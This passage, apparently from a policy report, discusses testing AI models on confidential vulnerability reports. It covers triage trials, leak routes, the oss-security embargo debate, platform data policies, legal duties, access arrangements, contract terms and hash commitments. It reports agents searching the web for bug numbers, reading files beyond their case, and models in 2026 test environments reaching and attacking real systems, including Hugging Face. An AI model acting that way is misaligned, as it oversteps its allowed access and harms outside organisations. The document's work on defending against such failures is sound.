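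Missed flaws are much harder to measure. Suppose one report in twenty describes a serious flaw, or 25 a year, and analysts without the model miss 10 per cent of them. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent, the trial would need about 200 serious flaws per group, which would take 16 years to collect. Such a rise would cancel the model's benefit. Saving 15 minutes on each of 500 reports gains 125 hours a year, but missing 2.5 more flaws would lose the same amount, at the 50 hours per flaw assumed earlier.

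The company could run the trial jointly with others. It could also add old reports of serious flaws, with known answers, to both queues, although this takes up time and analysts may recognise the cases.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial for vulnerability reports. The nearest examples come from security operations centres. The survey of alert screening describes an early trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novices, who were 25.9 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurate with the assistant. The survey notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product, that the participants knew whether they had the assistant, and that nobody has independently repeated the trial.

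The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared analysts with and without an AI product on two investigations. Those with the product were 45 and 61 per cent faster. They were 97 per cent accurate in the first investigation, compared with 86 per cent for those without it, and 85 per cent accurate in the second, compared with 81 per cent, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). Dropzone AI, which makes the product, supported the project but did not influence its content, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed and Consistency*.

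*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most detailed trial. Bono works for Microsoft and tested another of its products, a phishing triage agent. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group had no help. The second had a queue that the agent had sorted to put the likely malicious e-mails first, but didn't know about the agent. The third had the same queue and also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons.

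Bono then calculated what would happen if analysts read only the e-mails that the agent called malicious. With a perfect agent, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute as analysts without help. With an agent that had 80 per cent precision and recall, and more malicious e-mails in the queue, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, 83 per cent of the gain would come from skipping the e-mails the agent called harmless, and the rest from seeing its verdicts and reasons.

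The effect on missed attacks is less clear. Analysts using the 80 per cent agent had an average recall of 70 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for analysts without help. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the difference at 4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). He concludes that the higher productivity does not reduce protection, but the result is also compatible with a drop in recall of about 15 points.

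Bono also planted some wrong verdicts. When the agent called a malicious e-mail harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts without help. He therefore argues against having analysts reread what the agent dismisses, since they tend to agree with it. But given how much better the analysts without help did, rereading could be worthwhile if the analyst doesn't see the agent's verdict first. Each analyst worked through only one queue, so the trial couldn't measure later reversals or the age of a backlog.

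## What can leak when unpatched vulnerabilities are used as test data

A trial on incoming reports, like the one the fictional company could run, gives a model details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. These reports are the most realistic test cases because they include the doubtful claims that public databases leave out. They are also too new to be in a model's training data. But they are the most dangerous to leak, because an attacker who reads one can exploit a flaw that has no patch.

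Waiting removes much of this conflict, because a report becomes less dangerous as users install the fix and usually doesn't contaminate models until later, when developers train on it. Suppose the maintainers of the invented archive library release a fix 40 days after the report arrives, most users install it within another 60 days, and the first models trained on the advisory come out nine months after the report arrives. An evaluator could then use the case for more than five months with little danger and no contamination, as long as the agent can't look up the advisory. Only a trial in the live queue has to use the report before the fix is released.

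Some reports stay dangerous for much longer. By November 2026, maintainers still hadn't patched most of the findings Anthropic had reported. Even old reports closed as "invalid" can be unsafe to share, because analysts sometimes dismiss a real flaw by mistake, and then nobody works on a fix.

### One report's route through a test

Suppose the library's maintainers let an outside evaluator test a commercial model on the file-name report before the flaw is fixed. They send the report, the twenty-line script and the source code.

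Using an unpatched vulnerability as a test case puts copies of its details in the evaluator's storage and backups, and several staff members read the case to check it. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) advises assuming that anyone who receives such material may leak it. One break-in could also expose every case in the test, so a set of fifty unfixed flaws is a more attractive target than a single report.

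Running the test sends the vulnerability report to the model provider as part of the prompt. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with each step, so one case can appear in the provider's logs dozens of times. How long the provider keeps those logs depends on the contract. The provider's safety filters may also forward prompts about exploits to a human reviewer. If the contract allows it, the provider can later train a new model on the conversation, and that model might reveal the flaw to someone who asks about the same code.

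An agent with internet access can leak the report without a break-in. Le and colleagues saw agents search the web for a bug's issue number. If an agent searched for the archive library's name and "crash overlong file name", anyone reading the search company's logs could learn where to look for the flaw. The agent may also read files outside its own case. Dahlman quotes a statement that the coding tool Cursor's agent could read files without asking for confirmation. On the evaluator's computer, such an agent could open the folder with the other reports and send their contents to the provider. A mistake in the network settings could let data leak in other ways.

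Test results can remain after the test machine is deleted. Elastic checks each bug-bounty report on a temporary virtual machine, which uploads its results to Google's cloud storage before it shuts down. Anyone who can read that storage can still see what the model found.

Finally, the evaluator may publish transcripts so that others can check the scores. Even with the script removed, a single command that opens a source file at a particular line can reveal where the flaw is. A transcript may also describe flaws that nobody has reported, like those that Zhang and colleagues came across in Android apps, and delaying publication until the original flaw is fixed doesn't protect users from these.

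### The oss-security debate

In April 2026, maintainers began arguing about some of these risks on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. They were discussing everyday work on vulnerability reports, but an evaluator who sends an embargoed report to a commercial model takes similar risks.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the OpenStack cloud software, started the discussion on 28 April. He wrote that the operators of public language models were known to feed prompts and answers back into their training data, which could make that information easier for other users to find. He asked whether shorter embargoes would help. He also thought developers shouldn't use language models to write patches or advisories for flaws under embargo. A day later, he added that many of his projects' maintainers already relied on such tools so heavily that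 they resisted being told to stop.

Colleagues gave him two reasons to worry less. In some business contracts, the provider promises not to train on a customer's prompts or let information reach other customers. Also, new data took about six months to get into a public model, while OpenStack's embargoes last at most 90 days. Dahlman made a similar point about the mailing lists' 14-day limit, and doubted that providers used stored prompts across customers. But he noted that most providers collect training data from non-business users by default.

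Nobody cited a case in which a model had revealed an embargoed flaw to another user, but nobody gave a source for the six-month lag either. Stanley doubted that the lag was the same for every provider or would stay that long. He also questioned whether providers were competent enough to keep the promises in their contracts. The lag still seems a reasonable defence for ordinary embargoes, but it protects a test set less well because an evaluator may use the same cases for years. Once a case gets into a model, it is no longer a fair test, even if the flaw is harmless by then.

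There is better evidence for the debate's other worry, that a flaw found with a public model won't stay secret because other people can find it the same way. Clemens Lang, from Red Hat's cryptography team, said that independent groups using language models had reported the same flaw while it was under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman saw duplicate reports about the Linux kernel within the few days it took to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall said that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing project, were reported more than once. These are maintainers' impressions, not careful counts, but they come from three separate projects.

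Jacob Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public and refuse an embargo. He argued that an attacker with a similar model could be exploiting the flaw while the maintainers keep it secret. Willy Tarreau, who had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, already worked this way, leaving unneeded details out of his notes on each change and releasing the fix quickly. In his view, an attacker doesn't need the strongest model because a small one can find the same flaws if it runs several times.

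The Linux kernel project adopted much of this position in May. In its documentation, the project now tells reporters to treat flaws found with AI as public and send them directly to the responsible maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the documentation as saying that several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Alan Coopersmith thought the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree.

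These reports appear to conflict with Echo's comparison, in which three models found mostly different issues. The number of people searching may explain the difference. If 50 other groups search the same software during an embargo, and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The embargo can fail even if only a few of those groups are attackers, and we can't tell from the duplicate reports how many are, because attackers don't send reports.

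But not every flaw found with a model is easy to find again. Dahlman distinguished between a small model running on someone's desktop computer and a company spending tens of thousands of dollars on tokens. One of Stanley's colleagues argued that public models were slow and expensive, so the claim that "someone else could find it too" was true of any flaw, given enough time and money. Tarreau's point about repeated runs is a partial answer to that argument. Repeated runs also helped in A Security's test, but its planted flaws may be easier to find than those in the Linux kernel.

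Giving up secrecy also has drawbacks. Dahlman thought it wouldn't reduce the work or produce fixes sooner, because each public report would interrupt maintainers who were busy with something else. Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to turn a patch or announcement into an attack, so it matters more that everyone affected can patch at the same time. An account named ROI AI, writing from a company's sales address, claimed to be using language models to search bug reports, commit comments and code reviews for sensitive details that careless engineers had revealed. The account also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent OpenStack a dozen reports and OpenStack hadn't called any of them invalid or duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer reports written by AI, so silence proves little. He also suspected that the account was a machine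 promoting a product.

The danger a leak would add depends on how hard the flaw is to find. Sending a model provider a flaw that three groups have already reported probably adds little risk, but a report of one that a researcher found by hand after months of work may contain the only information an attacker is missing. A vendor that shares reports for testing could therefore start with flaws that several people have reported, although a test made only of those would contain too many easy cases.

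### HackerOne and its researchers' reports

HackerOne receives many reports of unfixed flaws. According to *What Happened to HackerOne?* by The CyberSec Guru, it counted 46,947 submissions in March 2026, about a quarter of them valid. On 26 January 2026, HackerOne had announced a penetration-testing service that combines autonomous agents with human experts. Researchers then asked whether the company had trained those agents on their submissions.

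HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied that the company trains generative AI models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through others, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*. Two other platforms, Intigriti and Bugcrowd, gave similar assurances about researchers' data.

Singh and Prins (2026) explain in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that the company's models do read submissions, for example to check whether a report is in scope or a duplicate. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are the only outside companies that process this data, and HackerOne prohibits both from keeping it or training on it. The CyberSec Guru distinguishes training, which changes a model's parameters, from reading a report to answer a question, which leaves them unchanged.

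HackerOne's other statements leave more room for doubt. Its *Beyond the Noise* advertises a triage system that "learns from the submissions it processes". Its *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) ban training generative AI and shared or general-purpose models without consent, but the company may still use what customers provide to train other machine-learning models, such as one that sorts reports by type of flaw. *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest* describes how past results guide later tests of the same customer's systems, and how feedback from each test goes into product development. It adds that the testing agents can't see reports from the bug-bounty platform unless a user supplies one.

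A researcher could object that learning from the outcomes of reports is no different from training a language model on them. The CyberSec Guru makes a milder version of this argument, that training is only one way to make money from the information in a report. Results from Zheng and colleagues support this, because giving GPT-5 similar past reports made it much better at rejecting invalid ones without any change to the model. If researchers object to HackerOne building better products from their work, it hardly matters whether the benefit comes from training or from a database of old decisions.

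The difference matters more for secrecy. HackerOne can delete a report from a database or limit who may retrieve it, but it can't easily remove one from a trained model. A program that only outputs "valid" or "duplicate" is also much less likely to reveal an exploit than one that writes text. So the objection is stronger on ownership and pay than on leaks.

Outsiders can check only part of the policy. HackerOne's bug-bounty programme lets researchers attack its AI system, Hai, and look for ways to read another customer's reports, but they can't inspect what Amazon or Anthropic keeps. The company's descriptions also differ on where the processing takes place. HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* says this happens entirely within HackerOne's own infrastructure, while Singh and Prins say it happens within the approved partners' infrastructure. *Hai Security & Trust* is older, and both descriptions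 may refer to the same protected cloud service, but a researcher can't tell which company's staff could reach a report.

### Whose consent an evaluator needs

A vulnerability report involves at least three parties: the person who wrote it, the vendor or project that has to fix the flaw, and the customers who use the software. These parties don't have equal control over what happens to the report.

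Researchers keep ownership of what they submit to HackerOne, but its terms for researchers (2026) give the platform a permanent, irrevocable licence to use those submissions for its business, including product development. HackerOne promises not to train language models on customers' confidential data without the customer's permission, but doesn't mention asking the researcher. Customers can switch off Hai, HackerOne's AI assistant, for their own staff, but HackerOne's triage service continues to use it.

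The terms don't make clear whether a customer may give a report to an outside evaluator. Researchers also grant each customer a permanent licence, but only "in connection with the Customer's use and receipt of the Services", which may not cover testing an unrelated company's model. A customer that enters material into HackerOne's AI tools must guarantee that it holds all the necessary rights and permissions, so the customer bears the risk if it doesn't.

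Sharing a report without asking the reporter can discourage people from sending more, even where the licence allows it. ROI AI complained that OpenStack had made one of its serious reports public, and wrote that it wouldn't have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. Nobody in the debate had asked researchers about private tests, though perhaps few would object to one as strongly.

The vendor's consent is just as necessary, because the vendor knows when a fix will be ready and what it has promised to others. One vendor can't decide alone about a shared library. If several operating systems include the invented archive library, their developers may all have agreed to the same embargo.

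Customers would suffer most from a leak, but a vendor can't ask them about an individual flaw, because telling thousands of organisations that an unfixed flaw exists would itself be a disclosure. The vendor has to decide for them, even though it gains from a better triage tool and they carry most of the risk. It can at least tell customers in advance that it shares reports for testing, and under what conditions. A customer whose records appear in a report, for instance in a screenshot, has a stronger claim to be asked. For other reports, permission from both the reporter and the vendor seems a sensible minimum.

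### Official advice and legal duties

In May 2026, the UK's NCSC published ten questions for organisations that want to find vulnerabilities with AI. It warned them not to rush in before considering the security, legal, operational and staffing risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. One question is what the organisation hopes to achieve. The NCSC's reasoning, as summarised in Vocolife's *NCSC*, is that finding flaws doesn't improve security by itself and could even make it worse. Other questions are whether AI is the best way to improve security and whether the organisation has a process for handling what the AI finds.

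Testing a model on reports of unpatched vulnerabilities adds danger without any benefit if the evaluator could answer the same question equally well using cases with published fixes. The evaluator also needs a way to report new flaws the model finds, because otherwise they remain in the transcripts and nobody fixes them.

Official guidance also recommends considering legal, contractual and security obligations before using an AI service that someone else runs. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* credits this advice to the UK centre, but the wording matches NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*. These obligations depend on where the companies involved are based and where they sell their products.

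In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty applies when a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw just because a model triggered it in an authorised test. If the test leaks and someone uses the flaw to attack a customer, the manufacturer has to report it.

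Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require a company that provides software or network equipment in China to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if no one has exploited it. The ministry may therefore have the details before a fix exists. The rules also forbid people who find or collect vulnerabilities from giving undisclosed ones to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A researcher in China who entered an unpublished report into a model run by an American company would probably break this rule, unless the flaw was in that company's own product.

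US law encourages sharing but doesn't require it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats and vulnerabilities to protect systems. Measuring a model's ability may not count as such a purpose, particularly if the results don't help anyone fix the flaw. In July, Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) warned in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* that the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on it has to check whether Congress has renewed it.

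The clearinghouse in their title, which the White House announced on 14 July, will collect vulnerability findings from open-source maintainers, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, and coordinate the fixes. Participation is voluntary. When Charfoos and colleagues wrote, the government hadn't named the companies involved or published rules for handling the data. They advise organisations to check first whether their agreements with customers and others allow them to share this information, and what confidentiality safeguards they would need.

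## Arrangements for giving evaluators access to sensitive reports

A company that has permission to use its vulnerability reports in a test still has to decide who can read them. It can keep the reports on its own machines, hand them over completely, or choose something in between. Wider access usually makes it possible to test more models or check the results better.

### From public cases to full transfer

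The safest reports to use are those already public. The fictional company could use published reports of vulnerabilities whose fixes came out months ago, much as the UK government's trial used only public code. Outsiders could then repeat the whole test. But the answers may be in the models' training data, and published reports include few of the worthless claims that fill a real queue.

Anonymised or rebuilt cases resemble the private queue more closely. Amazon's researchers did this in SIR-Bench by staging attacks based on old incidents. Vulnerability reports are harder to disguise because the source code identifies the product even with every name deleted, so the company would have to plant a similar flaw in a different program. If the original flaw is unusual and still unpatched, an expert who sees the copy may guess where to look for it.

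The company can use the original reports without sending them anywhere if it runs the model on its own machines, disconnected from the internet. This works for open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. The company can't test Claude or GPT models this way unless their makers agree to install them on its machines.

An outside evaluator can test a model without reading the reports by sending the company its prompts and grading software. The company runs the test and returns only the scores. Even the scores can reveal information about individual reports. If the company lists 60 valid cases one week and 59 after withdrawing one researcher's report, the evaluator can infer that the researcher had found a real flaw. Fixing the set of cases in advance prevents this. A bigger weakness is that the company chooses the cases, runs the model and reports the result, so a company that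 sells the tool being tested could pick easy cases.

The strongest commercial models normally run on the provider's servers. To use them, the company can ask for an account without data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them and doesn't train on them. HackerOne has similar terms with Amazon and Anthropic. Such an account removes most of the copies in the provider's logs, but the company can't verify the deletion. The company should also ask whether the terms cover error logs and prompts that a safety filter has flagged for human review.

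With a full transfer under contract, the evaluator receives the reports, code and past decisions. Its staff can question doubtful labels, investigate odd results and repeat the test with other models. But this arrangement creates more copies of the reports than any other.

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Arrangement | Leak risk | Realism | Can outsiders check the result? |
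|---|---|---|---|
| Public or patched cases | Very low | Limited by contamination and a lack of invalid reports | Yes, anyone can repeat the test |
| Anonymised or rebuilt cases | Low, unless someone recognises the flaw | Medium | Partly, because they can't see the originals |
| Model on the owner's machines | Low | High, but usually only for open-weight models | No |
| Owner runs the test and returns scores | Low with a local model, otherwise medium | High | They can check the method but not the cases |
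| Provider account without retention | Medium | High, including the strongest models | No |
| Full transfer under contract | High | High | The evaluator can, but the public can't |

The company can also combine arrangements. It could run all 240 of its private cases itself, record the results, and then let an evaluator read 30 cases chosen at random, while the other 210 stay inside the company. If the company had mislabelled 24 of the 240, the evaluator would have about a 97 per cent chance of drawing at least one mislabelled case.

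### Contract terms after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, faults in test environments revealed gaps in the usual contracts. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from environments that involved another company, according to a commentary in SC Media. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. The environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access, and the model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers disclosed all resulted from one fault in one test scenario.

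A company that lends its reports needs protection against such faults, even at the very low rate of three cases in 141,000 runs. Those cases harmed outside organisations, but an environment with the same fault could also leak any vulnerability reports stored in it.

**Network limits** should be specific, because a promise that "the environment is isolated" is of little use if the evaluator is mistaken about its settings. The contract can list the addresses that the test machine may contact, such as the model provider's, and require the evaluator to block all others. Before each batch of runs, the evaluator should try a forbidden connection to confirm that it fails. It should also check that no invented company or website in the test shares a name with a real one.

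**A record of the configuration** lets the evaluator work out later which runs were affected by a fault. The SC Media commentary recommends a dated record for every run, listing the harness version, the network rules actually in force, the targets, and the model and its safeguards. The record should also show whether other customers shared the environment and where the evaluator stored the evidence.

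Notification clauses usually cover only incidents in the customer's own test. The commentary argues that the evaluator should also have to report a serious fault in any configuration or shared service that the customer's runs used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The customer could then ask which of its past runs used the faulty set-up. Suppose an evaluator discovers in June that a network rule has been wrong since March. With good records, it can tell the customer that 12 of its 50 unpatched cases were run under that rule, and the customer can speed up those 12 fixes. Without those records, the customer has to treat all 50 as exposed.

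**Deleting transcripts** conflicts with this need for evidence. If the evaluator erases every transcript in April, nobody can tell in June what the model sent out. Detailed logs were valuable after a separate incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The evaluator could give the company an encrypted copy of the transcripts before deleting its own copies and backups. It can keep the configuration records for years, because they needn't contain anything about the vulnerabilities.

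**Liability** is harder to settle, because a leak can cost far more than the test. If the evaluator's fee is $50,000 and the contract limits damages to the fee, the company will bear at least $1.95 million of the cost of a leak that does $2 million of harm. A higher limit backed by insurance would help. The contract should also make hiding a fault more expensive for the evaluator than reporting it. Organisations that a model attacks by mistake aren't party to the contract, so the company and the evaluator should agree in advance who will contact and compensate them.

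### New flaws found during a test

The contract must also specify who reports any new flaws the model finds. Model providers have their own disclosure policies, but these may not suit the owner of the reports. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws OpenAI discovers in other people's software by reviewing code or using the product. A security engineer checks each finding, including those from automated systems, before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI reports privately by default and generally follows the recipient's procedure. Its staff also check whether OpenAI uses the affected software, so several teams may know about a flaw before a fix exists.

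OpenAI doesn't commit to a fixed publication date. It usually waits for the vendor's consent, but may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of an attack, if the vendor can't be reached or is unlikely to act, or if the law requires it. It may also publish to protect itself, its users or the public. It can sometimes pass the details to bodies such as CISA without asking the vendor.

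This flexibility helps a maintainer with hundreds of open reports, who might miss a fixed deadline despite working hard. But the maintainer can't predict when the details will come out, because OpenAI decides whether the response has been diligent enough. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* gives a more definite timeline. If a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even without a patch.

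OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract or rights, and that OpenAI may depart from it. The policy leaves open whether a flaw found in a customer's test counts as OpenAI's discovery. A company that tests OpenAI's models on sensitive code should therefore put its own rule for handling findings in the contract. For example, the contract could require the evaluator to send every new finding to the company first, and give the company a week to forward flaws in other people's software to the maintainers.

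### Proving later what a secret case contained

When the cases are secret, outsiders have to trust that nobody changed them after seeing the results. A hash commitment reduces the need for trust by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a modern function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

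For the invented archive report, the process would be:

1. The company saves the report and its triage decision in one file.
2. It generates a long random value and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the random value to the file, calculates the fingerprint of the two together, and publishes only the fingerprint.
4. After the fix is out, it publishes the file and the random value.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published fingerprint.

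As a formula, with SHA-3-512 as the hash function:

commitment = SHA-3-512(random value + file)

The random value prevents an attacker from guessing the file's contents and checking the guess against the hash. If the file named only one of 680 projects, one of 50 types of flaw and one of four severity levels, there would be 136,000 possible files, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds to find the match. If the file also contains a secret random value of 256 bits, an attacker would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each guess. This protection matters most for short answers such as "valid, medium", since a full report is already hard to guess.

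Anthropic uses commitments in its disclosure ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. Anthropic doesn't mention on the dashboard whether the hashed details include a random value. It publishes only the hash and a date until it has notified the maintainer. It adds the status, severity ratings and discovery date after sending the report, and the project and type of bug when the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger with a note.

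A matching hash proves that the details are the same ones Anthropic committed to, but not when it committed to them. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Someone outside the company needs a copy of the ledger from June to prove that an entry existed in June. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each dated version of the dashboard's data, so an outsider who saved only the hash could later check whether the data had changed.

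A commitment also doesn't prove that a flaw is real, that its stated severity is right, or that the list is complete. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, so at least 30,600 of them had no entry in the ledger. A dishonest test-maker could commit to two answers for the same report, "valid" and "invalid", and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Readers can detect this only by counting the commitments that nobody opens, so it helps that withdrawn entries remain visible.

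Commitments to the cases don't prove that the reported score is correct either. The company could also commit to the model's answers before grading them, but outsiders would still have to trust that the answers came from the model it named.

Commitments are more useful when combined with the audit of 30 cases. The company would publish 240 separate fingerprints before the test, and the evaluator would choose 30 of them afterwards. The company would then privately show the evaluator the files and random values behind those 30, so the check wouldn't have to wait for the fixes. Separate fingerprints also let the company publish each case as soon as it is safe. With a single fingerprint for the whole set, one unpatched flaw would delay the public check of the other 239.

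### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

A public body could collect sensitive reports from many companies and test AI models on them. The nearest thing in the United States is Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that the White House (2026) launched in July under an executive order of 2 June. It is supposed to collect findings, particularly those made with AI, check them, remove duplicates, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the fixes.

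The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Department of War, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Reports that pass the first screening become cases in VINCE, CISA's main platform for coordinated disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Carnegie Mellon University ran that platform until 17 September, when CISA replaced it with VINCE-NT, a version CISA hosts itself. Old case records will stay in the earlier system "for the foreseeable future", according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026), so both systems now need protection.

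The government has published little about how it will protect the reports. At the launch, an official said the administrators were still building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other open questions, including who takes part, how long findings stay within the group, and whether a software company may tell its own customers about them. Anthropic has said it will participate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SC Media asked CISA about the security improvements in VINCE-NT but had received no answer by publication.

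It is also unclear whether the government may use the reports for its own attacks. US agencies use a joint procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. CISA's disclosure policy exempts the reports CISA collects from that procedure, but the policy predates Gold Eagle. The White House didn't repeat the exemption in its statement launching Gold Eagle, which the Department of War helps to manage.

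Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, warns in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "bug jackpot" for attackers. She also notes that CISA's access keys for Amazon's cloud were in a public code repository for six months. In November, intruders got into some systems of FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that handles financial crime data, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. FinCEN is not Gold Eagle, but the two incidents are reason enough to ask for details before sending either agency a report. Responsibilities may also change, because Trump has replaced the national cyber director who presented Gold Eagle and the White House is reorganising its cyber structure, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

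Moussouris still sees "real value" in a clearinghouse that validates reports and removes duplicates before they reach maintainers, if the government runs it well. She told Cybersecurity Dive that Carnegie Mellon's team had too few funded analysts for a programme of this size (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, saw no need for it because private groups already do this work. Most researchers will probably keep reporting to vendors and maintainers first, which limits Gold Eagle's usefulness and the damage a break-in could do.

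The programme also depends on the legal protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress has extended the Act to 11 December 2026, and the House has passed a bill to extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the protection lapses, companies may have to rely on Gold Eagle's own contracts, the law firm Wiley notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

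Gold Eagle could become an unusually good source of test cases for evaluators, because it would hold reports about many vendors' products and decisions on which reports are valid or duplicates. The White House's launch statement doesn't provide for outside evaluators. If the government did give them access, the safest arrangement would be for Gold Eagle's operators to run the tests themselves and return only the scores. The operators need such tests anyway, because they plan to use AI to analyse and prioritise the reports.

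### Government tests of AI models

AI companies let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test their models. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. These agreements cover models, so a company that shared its vulnerability reports with CAISI would need separate terms. The company would also have to ask where the model runs, because if CAISI uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer receives the reports too.

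The White House has talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a separate framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models, but it doesn't plan to publish the details. A column in Semafor reports that the government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. People who spoke to Politico said the tests would cover only the top models from US developers.

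The column's case for secrecy is that early testing gives the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also keeps the test cases out of training data, and it is essential if any involve unpatched flaws. On the other side, regulators don't approve medicines or test cars by secret methods, and AI safety advocates doubt that a hidden process will protect anyone. Outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see, and published security tests have had many, from faulty labels to grading scripts that rejected good patches. The columnist suspects that the government has little to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is so new.

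These arguments justify hiding the cases much more than hiding the method. The government could publish the types of task, the number of cases, the margin of error and the threshold for concern while keeping every case secret. CWE-bench did something similar by releasing 100 of its 250 tasks. If even the threshold is too sensitive to publish, the government could publish a hash commitment to it before testing a model and reveal it later. The developer and the public could then check that nobody had changed the threshold after seeing the score.
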